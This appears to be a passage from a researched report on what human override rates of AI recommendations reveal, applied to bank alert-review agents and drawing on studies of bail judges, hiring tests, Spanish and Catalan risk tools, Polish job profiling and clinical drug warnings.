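Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. Researchers usually write sensitivity as d′, which is easy to confuse with the detection rate d. A threshold of zero lies halfway between the average suspicion for correct recommendations and the average for wrong ones, and a higher threshold means the investigator needs more evidence to disagree. Bank C has a sensitivity of 3.86 and a threshold of 0.65, while Bank D has a sensitivity of 1.91 and a threshold of 1.79. Bank D's investigators are therefore worse at recognizing errors and more reluctant to act on their suspicions.

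Managers at Bank D might respond by telling investigators to disagree more. The table shows the effect of lowering the threshold while sensitivity stays at 1.91 and the agent is still wrong 10% of the time.

| Threshold | Errors caught (d) | Correct recommendations overridden (f) | Override rate (R) | Override precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 20% | 0.3% | 2.3% | 88% |
| Lower | 50% | 2.8% | 7.5% | 66% |
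| Much lower | 90% | 27% | 33% | 27% |

To match Bank C's detection rate, these investigators would have to override a third of all recommendations, and nearly three-quarters of their overrides would be mistaken. The bank might still accept some more mistaken overrides in order to miss fewer launderers. But lowering the threshold for an override doesn't improve anyone's judgement, and someone who saw only the rate rise from 2.3% to 7.5% couldn't tell whether the threshold had dropped, the investigators had improved or the agent had got worse.

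*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar distinction without using thresholds. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation. It then separates two kinds of loss, one from following recommendations too often or too rarely and the other from being unable to tell one situation from another. An override rate measures reliance under this definition, since it is one minus the share of recommendations that investigators follow, but the second kind of loss has to be measured separately.

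People who seem good at rejecting bad advice may just dislike changing their minds. *Beyond AI advice* analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on subjects ranging from skin cancer to deepfakes. When people's first view conflicted with the AI's advice, they kept their own view 80% of the time if the advice was wrong, and 66% of the time if the advice was right and they were wrong. The 80% is also not the share of all wrong advice that people caught, because it leaves out cases where the person had made the same mistake as the AI.

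AI recommendations can also shift a person's threshold, meaning how much evidence they need to reach a conclusion, without changing their overall accuracy. Benk and Miller asked 290 people to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme, with different kinds of help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who saw its recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was present than people without AI help. The two groups were about equally accurate overall but made a different mix of errors. People who could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as those without help, and took longer. Knowing more about the task made people better at telling whether the theme was present but did not prevent the shift. These were members of the public solving word puzzles, so the size of the effect may be quite different among bank investigators,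 but a bank that tracked only the accuracy of final decisions would miss a shift like this.

The threshold can also depend on how rare errors are, so e and d don't vary independently. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, including searches of luggage scans and medical images. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one and missed more of them, but their sensitivity didn't change consistently. In some of the experiments the paper cites, rarity alone raised the share of missed targets from 10% to between 30% and 40%.

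If investigators behave the same way, a better agent will bring less benefit than its accuracy suggests. Suppose an update cuts the agent's errors from 400 a month to 100, but investigators catch only 65% of them, down from 90%, because errors have become rare. Investigators then miss 35 errors a month instead of 40, and justified overrides fall from 360 to 65.

The effect in banks may be smaller. Most of these experiments compared targets that appeared about half the time with targets that appeared 2% to 5% of the time, a much bigger drop than most agent updates would cause. Caruso and colleagues also found larger shifts when people learned after every decision whether they were right, and investigators rarely learn this about a closed alert.

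### How much of the rate is chance

A bank could know R very precisely from a million reviews and still be unable to tell whether it was more like Bank C or Bank D. Too few reviews leave R itself uncertain, which matters most for individual investigators, whose rates managers may want to compare.

An investigator who overrides nothing in 300 reviews may still override occasionally. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains the rule of three, which medical researchers use when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. Dividing 3 by the number of observations gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, so 0 in 300 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which comes to 0.99% for 300 reviews. After 30 reviews without an override, the true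 rate could be as high as 9.5%.

An investigator who overrides 2% of recommendations in the long run and reviews 200 in a month has about a 1.8% chance (0.98^200) of accepting all of them. A month with no overrides may therefore look suspicious for one named person, but in a team of 50 such investigators, the chance that at least one has such a month is about 59%. On average, two or three others will have a rate of 4% or more. Ranking the team by override rate could therefore make one investigator look like a rubber-stamper and a few look like sceptics, even though all 50 have the same habits.

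Tu and Gilthorpe (2007), in *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?*, found that death rates at 152 English hospital trusts varied more among small trusts than large ones, as chance alone would predict. The typical random error in a rate shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. For a true override rate of 2%, this error is about one percentage point with 200 reviews and 0.1 percentage points with 20,000.

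Chance can hide real differences as well as create false ones. *Feasibility of Comparing the Results of Pancreatic Resections between Surgeons* calculated that a surgeon who performs 50 operations a year would stand out only with a death rate more than five times the average, if the test wrongly flagged just one surgeon in a thousand. Investigators handle more cases than surgeons do, but a bank that divides the override rate by direction and alert type soon has equally small numbers. If an investigator reviews 200 recommendations and 20 are escalations, there are only 20 chances for a downward override, and making none is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%.

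These calculations assume that every recommendation has the same chance of being overridden and that one override doesn't make another more likely. Real alerts don't meet these assumptions. If an update makes the agent misread birth dates, the investigator who gets that week's sanctions alerts may override dozens of them, while a colleague working on structuring alerts overrides none. Override rates will therefore vary more between equally careful investigators than the formulas predict, unless the bank assigns alerts at random.

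Adding up several months of decisions helps show whether a reviewer's low override rate is due to chance. A reviewer who accepts 2,400 recommendations in a row over a year, while colleagues with the same mix of alerts override 2%, hasn't done so by chance.

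## Why override rates fall very low

Once a bank has ruled out chance, a very low override rate has several possible explanations. Investigators may be deferring to the agent, or they may disagree with it but find overriding too much trouble. The agent may be right nearly every time, or the alerts may be so easy that anyone would reach the same disposition. The agent may also have learned from the same investigators' past decisions, so that both make the same mistakes. More than one of these explanations can be true, but each should leave a different pattern in the bank's records. Some of these patterns show up only in a blind review, in which someone judges the alert without seeing the agent's recommendation.

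| Explanation | Pattern to expect |
|---|---|
| Accurate agent | Blind reviewers find few errors among accepted recommendations, and overrides rise if an update makes the agent worse |
| Easy caseload | Overrides cluster in the harder alert types, where the rate is much higher |
| Deference | Overrides stay flat when the agent gets worse, and investigators disagree with it far more often if they decide first |
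| Override button hard to use | Disagreement turns up in chat messages, rewritten narratives or altered inputs, and overrides jump when the form gets simpler |
| Shared mistakes | Colleagues doing a blind review agree with the agent, but outsiders or later evidence do not |

### Easy alerts, deference and shared mistakes

When most cases are easy for the agent, the override rate can be very low even if reviewers catch most of its errors. Suppose investigators review 9,000 name matches, of which the agent gets 10 wrong, and 1,000 structuring alerts, of which it gets 50 wrong. If they catch 80% of the errors in each group and make no mistaken overrides, the override rate is 0.48% overall and 4% for the structuring alerts. If the bank then lets the agent close the name matches by itself, the reported rate rises to 4%, although the investigators are no more careful than before.

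Deference has several causes. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Another is anchoring, which makes people agree more readily with a decision if they see it before forming their own. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* adds that people may feel unqualified to challenge a system that handles specialised data, or may fear the consequences of overriding it if it later proves right.

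Mistakes that the agent shares with investigators are the hardest to detect. If a team has always closed cash-deposit alerts without opening the card receipts, an agent trained on its past dispositions may learn to ignore the receipts too. Investigators can then study each recommendation carefully and still agree with it. A blind review by a colleague doesn't help, because the colleague would close the same alerts, and the bank therefore underestimates the agent's error rate. Exposing the mistake takes a reviewer with different habits or outside evidence such as a subpoena.

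Retraining can make this worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns of a feedback loop in which training reinforces the effects of poor oversight. For example, a bank that retrains its agent on last year's sign-offs treats every recommendation approved unread as a correct answer.

### Polish caseworkers who could change the inputs

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Caseworkers made the final decision but changed fewer than 4% of the profiles, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*.

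The software scored answers to 24 questions about each person. It took eight answers from existing records, and the caseworker chose the other 16 from fixed lists during an interview. A secret formula then turned the scores into a profile. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) explains that caseworkers had to justify their choice only if it differed from the algorithm's, so accepting was always less work. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, also reported that the rules made it hard to change a person's category.

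But caseworkers sometimes influenced the result through the answers they entered, and those who got the profile they wanted had no reason to override it. The 4% override rate therefore understates their influence, though they weren't necessarily correcting mistakes. A caseworker who picks answers to get someone onto a training course may be fixing a bad classification or ignoring the facts.

Many wrong profiles seem to have got through. The law required help that was appropriate to each person's needs, but the labour ministry tuned the formula to put 60% of people in the middle profile and 20% in each of the others. It later changed the split to 15–70–15, and estimated that this would affect the classification of more than 10% of the unemployed. The old and new profiles can't both have been the best fit for any of those people, so at least one version of the formula must have been wrong for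 more than 5% of the unemployed. If caseworkers corrected fewer than 4% of profiles throughout, they can't have caught all of those errors, and the algorithm's accuracy can explain at most part of the low override rate.

*How Context Matters*, a 2025 article on the same system, argues that earlier research focused too much on the mental limitations that make people over-rely on machines. It finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology also shaped how caseworkers oversaw the algorithm. A bank with a similar override rate would therefore need to examine the form and the workload as well as the investigators.

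### The 95% figure in Spanish policing

Spain's interior ministry has used a system called VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again after she reports him. In the version introduced in 2019, police marked 35 risk indicators as present or absent, and the system assigned one of five risk levels, which determined how much protection the woman received. Eticas, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, reported in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) that officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases, and concluded that they were delegating their agency to the system.

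The 95% figure comes from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona, not from the audit, and predates the version of VioGén that Eticas examined. Officials were still giving much the same number a decade later, however, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation carried by The Star. Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, credits the figure to the audit and calls human oversight of the system a formality. By then the ministry had removed VioGén's lowest risk level and required officers to gather more information about each woman's circumstances, so the old figure may no longer apply.

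In one passage, Eticas also writes as if 95% of officers had left the scores alone. That would be damning, because hardly any officer would ever have disagreed with a score. But if officers leave 95% of scores unchanged, every officer could still be changing one score in twenty.

Eticas says officers could only raise a score. If so, the remaining 5% were all upward overrides, in which an officer judged the danger to be greater than the algorithm's score indicated. That rate is much higher than Bank A's upward rate of 0.33% in the earlier example, and it is hard to call this rubber-stamping without knowing how many scores were too low.

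Officers did not always keep to the rule. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case in which the algorithm assessed a woman as at low risk and the officers recorded the lowest level instead, without making further inquiries. In September 2020 a Spanish court ruled against the interior ministry for failing to protect her adequately. This change would count as an override in a log, but it is not evidence of a careful review.

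In a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, the system had scored 55 of the women (56%) at negligible or low risk. Those two levels covered a larger share of all active cases, 87% in 2021. The count doesn't show how many of those 55 scores a careful officer would have had grounds to raise.

Officers may defer to the scores more when they are busy. Eticas cites an observation from 2020 that officers relied on the scores more as the pandemic increased their workload. A heavier workload doesn't make the scores more accurate, so this suggests officers checked them less, though the mix of cases may also have changed during lockdowns.

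Juan José López-Ossorio, the psychologist in charge of VioGén, has a more favourable view. He told ABC News that officers who have used the tool a lot tend to trust its results. Their trust may have some basis, because the police can learn of a mistake when a woman reports another attack, as about 14% of those scored at low risk did. Bank investigators seldom get such feedback, so their trust in an agent is weaker evidence that it is accurate.

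### Why agreement in Catalan prisons is hard to interpret

Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate inmates' risk of reoffending. Staff interview each inmate and enter risk factors, and the tool rates the risk as low, medium or high. About 100 professionals called validators then decide whether the rating fits. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, an official says that the validators' decision matches the tool's result "in 95% of cases, if not more". This is an estimate, and the article gives no period or case count for it.

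Commentators disagree about what a low override rate means. Eticas says that in most cases people seem to accept the tool's evaluation by default. Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied the tool, finds it about as accurate as human experts.

Comparable accuracy alone would not produce 95% agreement. A 2014 official report found that the tool had given a medium or high risk rating to 77% of the people who went on to reoffend and a low risk rating to 57% of those who didn't, so its overall accuracy was between 57% and 77%. If two judges are each right 77% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on only about 65% of cases (0.77² + 0.23²). To agree on 95%, both would have to be right about 97% of the time.

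So either the validators follow the tool, or both tend to be wrong about the same people. The second is plausible even if the validators don't defer to the tool, since both work from the same interviews and some reoffending can't be foreseen from a file. Similarly, a bank's investigators and agents can both miss laundering when the records they share contain no sign of it.

A better test would be how validators handled a known weakness in the tool. An audit by the firm Dribia, which had access to data from 2015 to 2020, found that the tool did not detect that inmates under 30 who had been violent in prison were likely to reoffend (Euronews, 2024). If validators were using their own judgement, they should have raised the risk level for this group more often than for others. If they did not, it is more likely that they deferred to the tool or missed the same pattern.

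### Permission requests from coding agents

AI coding agents often ask for permission before running a command or editing a file. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that users of its agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of these requests. The company treated this as a sign of approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and introduced a mode that has a classifier make many of the decisions instead.

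The 7% that users don't approve is higher than the Polish correction rate, but the two are not comparable. A coding agent asks permission for many small steps in a task that the user requested, and most of those steps are probably harmless. The user may refuse a step because it is dangerous, or only because they have thought of a quicker way. An attentive user would also approve most steps, so evidence of fatigue has to come from something other than a high approval rate.

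Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows why approvals alone are a poor guide to supervision. New users let Claude Code proceed without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Investigators have less freedom to do this where a bank requires a sign-off on every alert, and fatigue is a serious risk if hundreds of those alerts are trivial.

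### Whether people reject bad advice more often than good

A low override rate matters less if the few overrides fall mostly on wrong recommendations. In 2023 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a related test with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier completed a timed addition task and decided how much of a sum to repay to a lender. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had performed.

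About a third of the professionals worked alone. The rest saw grades from either a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both, strongly favouring men and slightly favouring Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that participants were no more likely to follow a fair AI system than a generic one that discriminated. Participants who worked alone favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair system and became a preference for men with the generic one.

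Yet these people often went against the AI. Even when its overall grade for one applicant was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. The researchers call this algorithm aversion and say they did not observe automation bias. People can therefore reject much of an AI's advice and still fail to catch the advice they are there to stop.

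The experiment is weaker evidence about whether people catch errors, because the discriminatory advice was not wrong by the measure that determined participants' pay. In the lending task, the generic system predicted performance with 92% accuracy and the fair system with 85%. Participants had an ethical reason to distrust the generic system but no financial one, and in follow-up interviews they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

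*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines decisions by staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who screen calls about possible child abuse. The staff see a risk score when they decide whether to order an investigation. A technical fault had miscalculated some of the scores, and the researchers could compare the score on the screen with the correct one. Staff followed erroneous scores less often than correct ones, even when overriding required a supervisor's approval, though they did not catch every error.

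The difference in information may explain much of the contrast. Call screeners could compare the score with the caller's allegations, whereas participants in the European experiment saw only the few facts that the AI had used. An investigator who reads only the agent's summary is like those participants, while one who opens the original records is closer to the screeners. When a bank discovers a fault in its agent, it can also repeat the Allegheny comparison by checking whether investigators overrode the affected recommendations more often than the others. If they didn't, they probably weren't noticing the errors.

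Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. In a 2023 study that EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors six written cases and let them consult ChatGPT's diagnoses. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six diagnoses. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others, although all of them had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

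The doctors who saw wrong suggestions evidently rejected many of them, or their scores would have fallen further. But half of their cases contained a wrong suggestion, which gave them more reason to stay alert than an investigator whose agent is wrong once in a hundred alerts.

People may also check the wrong thing. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. An investigator who confirms that every link in the agent's rationale works may be making the same mistake, because working links don't show that the agent retrieved the right records.

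### When a near-zero rate proves rubber-stamping

A near-zero override rate proves rubber-stamping only if enough wrong recommendations reached the investigators. The share of errors they detect can be at most R/e, the override rate divided by the agent's error rate. At an override rate of 0.1%, that ceiling is 5% if the agent is wrong 2% of the time, but 100% if it is wrong 0.1% of the time.

If investigators override nothing in a few hundred reviews, the agent may have made no errors for them to catch. That explanation is less plausible over 10,000 reviews. Even if the agent is wrong only once in 1,000 recommendations, investigators who catch half of its errors have less than a 1% chance of making no overrides in that many reviews.

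The agent's accuracy is most plausible as the explanation for a low override rate where the evidence is simple and decisive, such as sanctions alerts in which a birth date rules out the match. It is less plausible for structuring alerts, where investigators have to judge whether a customer's explanation makes sense, and careful people often disagree. A bank can measure how often they disagree by giving the same alerts to two investigators separately, without the agent's recommendation. If the two reach different dispositions on 8% of alerts but override the agent on only 0.2%, its accuracy is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because even a perfect agent would disagree with at least one of them on every alert where they differed.

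The gap still doesn't prove carelessness. An investigator who would have escalated a borderline alert may read the agent's reasons for closing it and find them good enough. Some disagreement may also appear in the chat log instead of the override count, just as Polish caseworkers' disagreement appeared in the answers they entered. Even when the figures prove that investigators miss most errors, the investigators may have reviewed the files, since the agent may have left out the crucial record.

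A bank also can't use its agent's accuracy to rebut the charge of rubber-stamping, because accuracy doesn't measure how investigators would respond to a mistake. To find that out, the bank would need to see how they handle recommendations it knows are wrong, for example by planting test cases in their queues.

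## Why override rates rise very high

Before a bank can take a high override rate as a sign of good review, it has to find out what investigators are rejecting and why. A team that rejects a fifth of its agent's recommendations is not approving everything automatically, but the rejections may be mistaken, or most of them may correct the same error, which somebody should have fixed in the agent's instructions.

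### What investigators may be reacting to

The simplest explanation for a very high override rate is that the agent is weak. If it misreads documents or draws poor conclusions, careful investigators will override it often, across many alert types and for many reasons. Blind reviewers will disagree with the agent about as often as the investigators do. Supervisors tend to read frequent overrides as a sign of a poor model.

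An agent can also follow its instructions perfectly when they no longer match the bank's policy. Overrides then cluster in one alert type and one direction, share a reason code, and often begin on the day the policy changed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. Of about 1,500 kinds of pop-up alert examined, 11 produced nearly half of all overrides, where an override was any alert that staff did not act on. Overrides of one alert, about patients whose isolation precautions did not fit their infection, rose sharply in April 2023, around the time the hospitals stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic. Its designers had meant it for infection-control administrators, and the nurses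 who now received it thought the task was outside their job.

Investigators may also know something that the agent doesn't. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Clinicians overrode 60% of the warnings when the patient had taken such painkillers before, but only 4% when the patient had not. They may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug before would tolerate it again. The override rate was 4% in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology, but that difference is weak evidence about which department was more careful.

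When a bank's investigators have information the agent lacks, blind reviewers who see only the agent's records will side with the agent, which makes a justified override look like a mistake. If the bank gives the agent that information, these overrides should become rarer.

Distrust of the agent produces a different pattern. Suppose the agent recommends closing an alert, and the police arrest the customer a month later. Investigators who hear about it may start rejecting sound recommendations as well as bad ones, even for alert types unrelated to the mistake. Some may escalate mainly to protect themselves from blame. The override rate jumps soon after the news and may fall again as people forget, even if nobody has changed the agent.

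Override rates can also be high in the first weeks of a new system, while investigators are learning when to rely on it and the bank is still correcting its instructions. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) found that the benefit of a new hiring test seemed to grow over time, and suggests that managers needed practice to use it well. A falling override rate after launch fits this explanation, but the rate would also fall if investigators were paying less attention. The log's version field can help distinguish between these explanations.

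### More overrides than errors

If a bank has measured the agent's error rate, e, it can calculate how many overrides must be mistaken. Investigators can't correctly override more recommendations than are wrong, so any overrides beyond that number reverse correct recommendations. This puts a ceiling on override precision, the share of overrides in which the agent was wrong:

override precision ≤ e/R

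Suppose the agent is wrong 5% of the time and investigators override 20% of its recommendations. In 10,000 reviews, the agent makes 500 errors and investigators override it 2,000 times. Even if they catch every error, 1,500 of their overrides, or 75%, are mistaken, and if they catch none, all 2,000 are.

Frequent overrides show that investigators act on their own views, but not that those views are better than the agent's. Researchers have tested this in other fields by comparing the results of overrides with what would have happened if people had followed the recommendations.

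### Bail judges and a risk score

Bail judges decide whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail before trial. In one large mid-Atlantic city, an algorithm gives them a score for the risk that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again, and recommends release or detention. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

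A judge who releases few people will see little misconduct, even if they choose poorly. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the city had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

Some of those low-scoring defendants had stayed in jail, so nobody knew how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges roughly at random within each shift, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates across all the judges and extrapolated to the misconduct rate if everyone below that score went free.

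An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, overriding raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Most judges apparently did no better than if they had picked defendants at random. Misconduct among the people they released was 15.9%, while the estimate for releasing everybody was 14.7%, which would mean that the people they detained were safer on average than those they released. That comparison is less certain than the main result, because the 14.7% could easily be off by a percentage point or more.

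The other 10% of judges, about six people, did better than the algorithm. Nobody could have picked them out by their override rates, because Angelova and colleagues found no significant relationship between how often judges overrode the algorithm and how well they did. The stronger and weaker judges also overrode it at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar inputs to the algorithm. Years of experience made no detectable difference either.

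The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. Weaker judges were more likely to detain people with no phone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. In a survey, the stronger judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, and the weaker judges on demographic factors such as race.

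Weaker judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been involved in an alleged serious violent crime. Their release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, even though the case had almost no bearing on the next defendants. Stronger judges' rates hardly moved. Across all judges, release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift. Investigators who lose trust in an agent after one notorious mistake might similarly override it more often for a while, without improving the decisions.

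### Managers who hired against a test

Hoffman and colleagues studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs comparable to data entry or call-center work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from best to worst, but managers could still hire anyone. After the firms introduced the test, 445 managers made about 91,000 hires.

The researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant went unhired. They divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible with the same applicants and number of jobs. The average was 22%, which is not comparable with a 22% override rate because it is a share of possible exceptions rather than of decisions.

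The main measure of a hire's quality was how long the person stayed. Tenure mattered to the firms because they paid for weeks of training and half of new workers left within about 99 days. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation (roughly ten percentage points) above average hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. Introducing the test lengthened job tenure by about 25% at locations with an average exception rate, but by less than half as much at locations one standard deviation above average.

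Some applicants whom managers had passed over got a job in a later month, which allowed a more direct comparison. They stayed 12% to 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. Passed-over green applicants also stayed about 4% longer than the yellow ones hired first, but that difference could be due to chance.

The study has a weakness that the bail study does not, because the researchers could see hires but not job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have ignored the test. The results were similar when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where managers were less likely to run out of green applicants. Hoffman and colleagues also measured an average tendency and did not identify which managers, if any, improved on the test. They accept that limiting discretion could be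 bad for managers with valuable knowledge of their own.

### What outcomes can miss

Hoffman and colleagues could measure hourly output for a quarter of workers, and among them found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people. This addresses the objection that these studies use the wrong outcome to judge overrides, since a manager might knowingly hire someone who will leave soon but work faster.

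The reply is also fairly weak for bail, because the law in that city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues still tested other goals. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. About a third of judges produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm, but judges who did better on fairness also tended to be more accurate, so a trade-off between fairness and accuracy doesn't explain the poor results.

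This reply is stronger in alert review, where the outcome is usually unknown and the file may not contain everything the investigator knew. An investigator might escalate because of a confidential police inquiry that neither the agent nor the QA reviewer can see. When the file doesn't support an override, the reviewer should record it as unsupported and ask the investigator about it before calling it wrong.

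### Drug warnings that doctors override

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and unsuitable doses, and doctors override most of the warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies with override rates from 46% to 96%. In many of the studies, doctors, pharmacists or nurses later checked the patients' records to judge whether the overrides were appropriate. The share they judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%.

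These rates are not directly comparable with a bank's. The software issues a warning only when a prescription the doctor has already chosen conflicts with its rules, so the denominator contains only disagreements. A bank's agent makes a recommendation on every alert it reviews, including thousands that nobody would dispute. But the reviewers' judgements show that similarly high override rates can contain very different proportions of good and bad overrides.

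*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) looked at warnings about drugs for patients with weak kidneys. Prescribers overrode 78% of 4,120 warnings. Reviewers checked 289 of the overrides against six months of kidney tests, the doctors' notes and the patient's history with the drug, and judged 29% of them appropriate.

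At another hospital, users overrode every kidney-related warning in a new record system, according to EHRIntelligence's *Users Override Clinical Decision Support Alerts at High Rates*. Reviewers approved 90.5% of the overrides for one type of warning and 76.5% for another. The table also includes two intensive-care studies from the review by Poly and colleagues.

| Kidney-related warnings | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
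|---|---|---|
| Primary care, 2009–2011 | 78% | 29% |
| Intensive care, 2009–2011 | 74% | 27% |
| Intensive care, 2016–2017 | 97% | 88% |
| New record system, first warning type | 100% | 90.5% |
| New record system, second warning type | 100% | 76.5% |

Where override rates in the table are highest, the share of justified overrides is also highest, probably because those warnings were the least useful. In the new record system, reviewers found only 12.5% of the first type of warning appropriate. Users overrode every warning, which they could have done without reading any, so the 90.5% of overrides judged justified reflects poor warnings rather than skill at telling good ones from bad.

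*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alarms can also make overriding automatic, so that clinicians miss the warnings that could prevent harm. The nonsense that doctors typed as override reasons at the two Saudi hospitals is consistent with this. Harvard RMF summarizes an intensive-care study in which about four in five overrides were appropriate, but the inappropriate ones were six times as likely to be associated with actual or potential harm from a drug.

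A clinician's override rate is a poor guide to whether their overrides are appropriate. In the study by Cho and colleagues, the most frequent overriders rejected 95% of kidney warnings and the comparison group rejected 79%, yet reviewers judged similar shares of their overrides appropriate, 28% and 32%. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* sampled drug-interaction overrides by the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, also at practices linked to Harvard hospitals in 2009–2011, and found 68% appropriate. Clinicians who override constantly may therefore be right most of the time about drug interactions but wrong most of the time about kidney warnings.

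The form of the warning also affects override rates. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, ordinary warnings stopped 54% and reminders stopped 1%. The combined rate was 33%, which is a poor guide to the rate for any one type.

### From warnings to agents that give reasons

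Most of this evidence is old. The hiring study first appeared in 2015, the bail data end in early 2020, and many of the prescribing records are older still. The tools studied produced a color, a score or a short warning, while a language-model agent explains its recommendation and can answer questions about it. These explanations make the agent's mistakes easier to find, but they can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing.

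Recent studies show people erring in both directions. In a 2025 experiment by Qazi and colleagues, doctors accepted too much of ChatGPT's bad advice. *Beyond AI advice* found that people often kept a wrong view when the AI was right.

If written reasons make people more likely to agree, a 20% override rate is more surprising for an agent than for a pop-up warning. A bank would have good cause to suspect a fault in the agent or its instructions, but it would still need to check whether the investigators were right to override it.

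### One faulty instruction

A single badly designed rule can account for much of a high override rate. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at a teaching hospital overrode 88% of 38,409 warnings about very severe interactions. Half of the warnings concerned one combination of blood thinners. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of them, which suggests that most were harmless. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical center where 92% of alerts were clinically insignificant. After the center made its alert criteria more selective, alerts fell by 75% and doctors accepted the remaining ones more readily.

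The same thing could happen in alert review. Suppose a bank's override rate jumps from 2% to 12.6% in July, when investigators override 1,256 of 10,000 recommendations. The bank sorts the overrides by alert type and direction and finds that 1,080 are downward and concern cash deposits by seasonal businesses, such as beach cafés. The agent had recommended escalating 1,200 alerts about such deposits, and investigators closed 90% of them. They overrode only 176 of the other 8,800 recommendations, which is still 2%.

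The same complaint recurs in the free text: the agent divides a café's yearly takings by twelve and treats anything far above that as unexplained cash. Bank policy is to compare July with the previous July. The faulty instruction had been there since the launch but caused little trouble in winter.

The bank corrects the instruction and reruns the 1,200 alerts, and the agent now recommends closing most of them. In August, with a similar mix of alerts, investigators override 2% of recommendations on seasonal businesses and 2% of the rest, so the overall rate is back to 2%, although the investigators and the model are the same as in July. If the rate had stayed near 12%, the bank would have had to look for another cause, such as distrust or a habit of closing these alerts.

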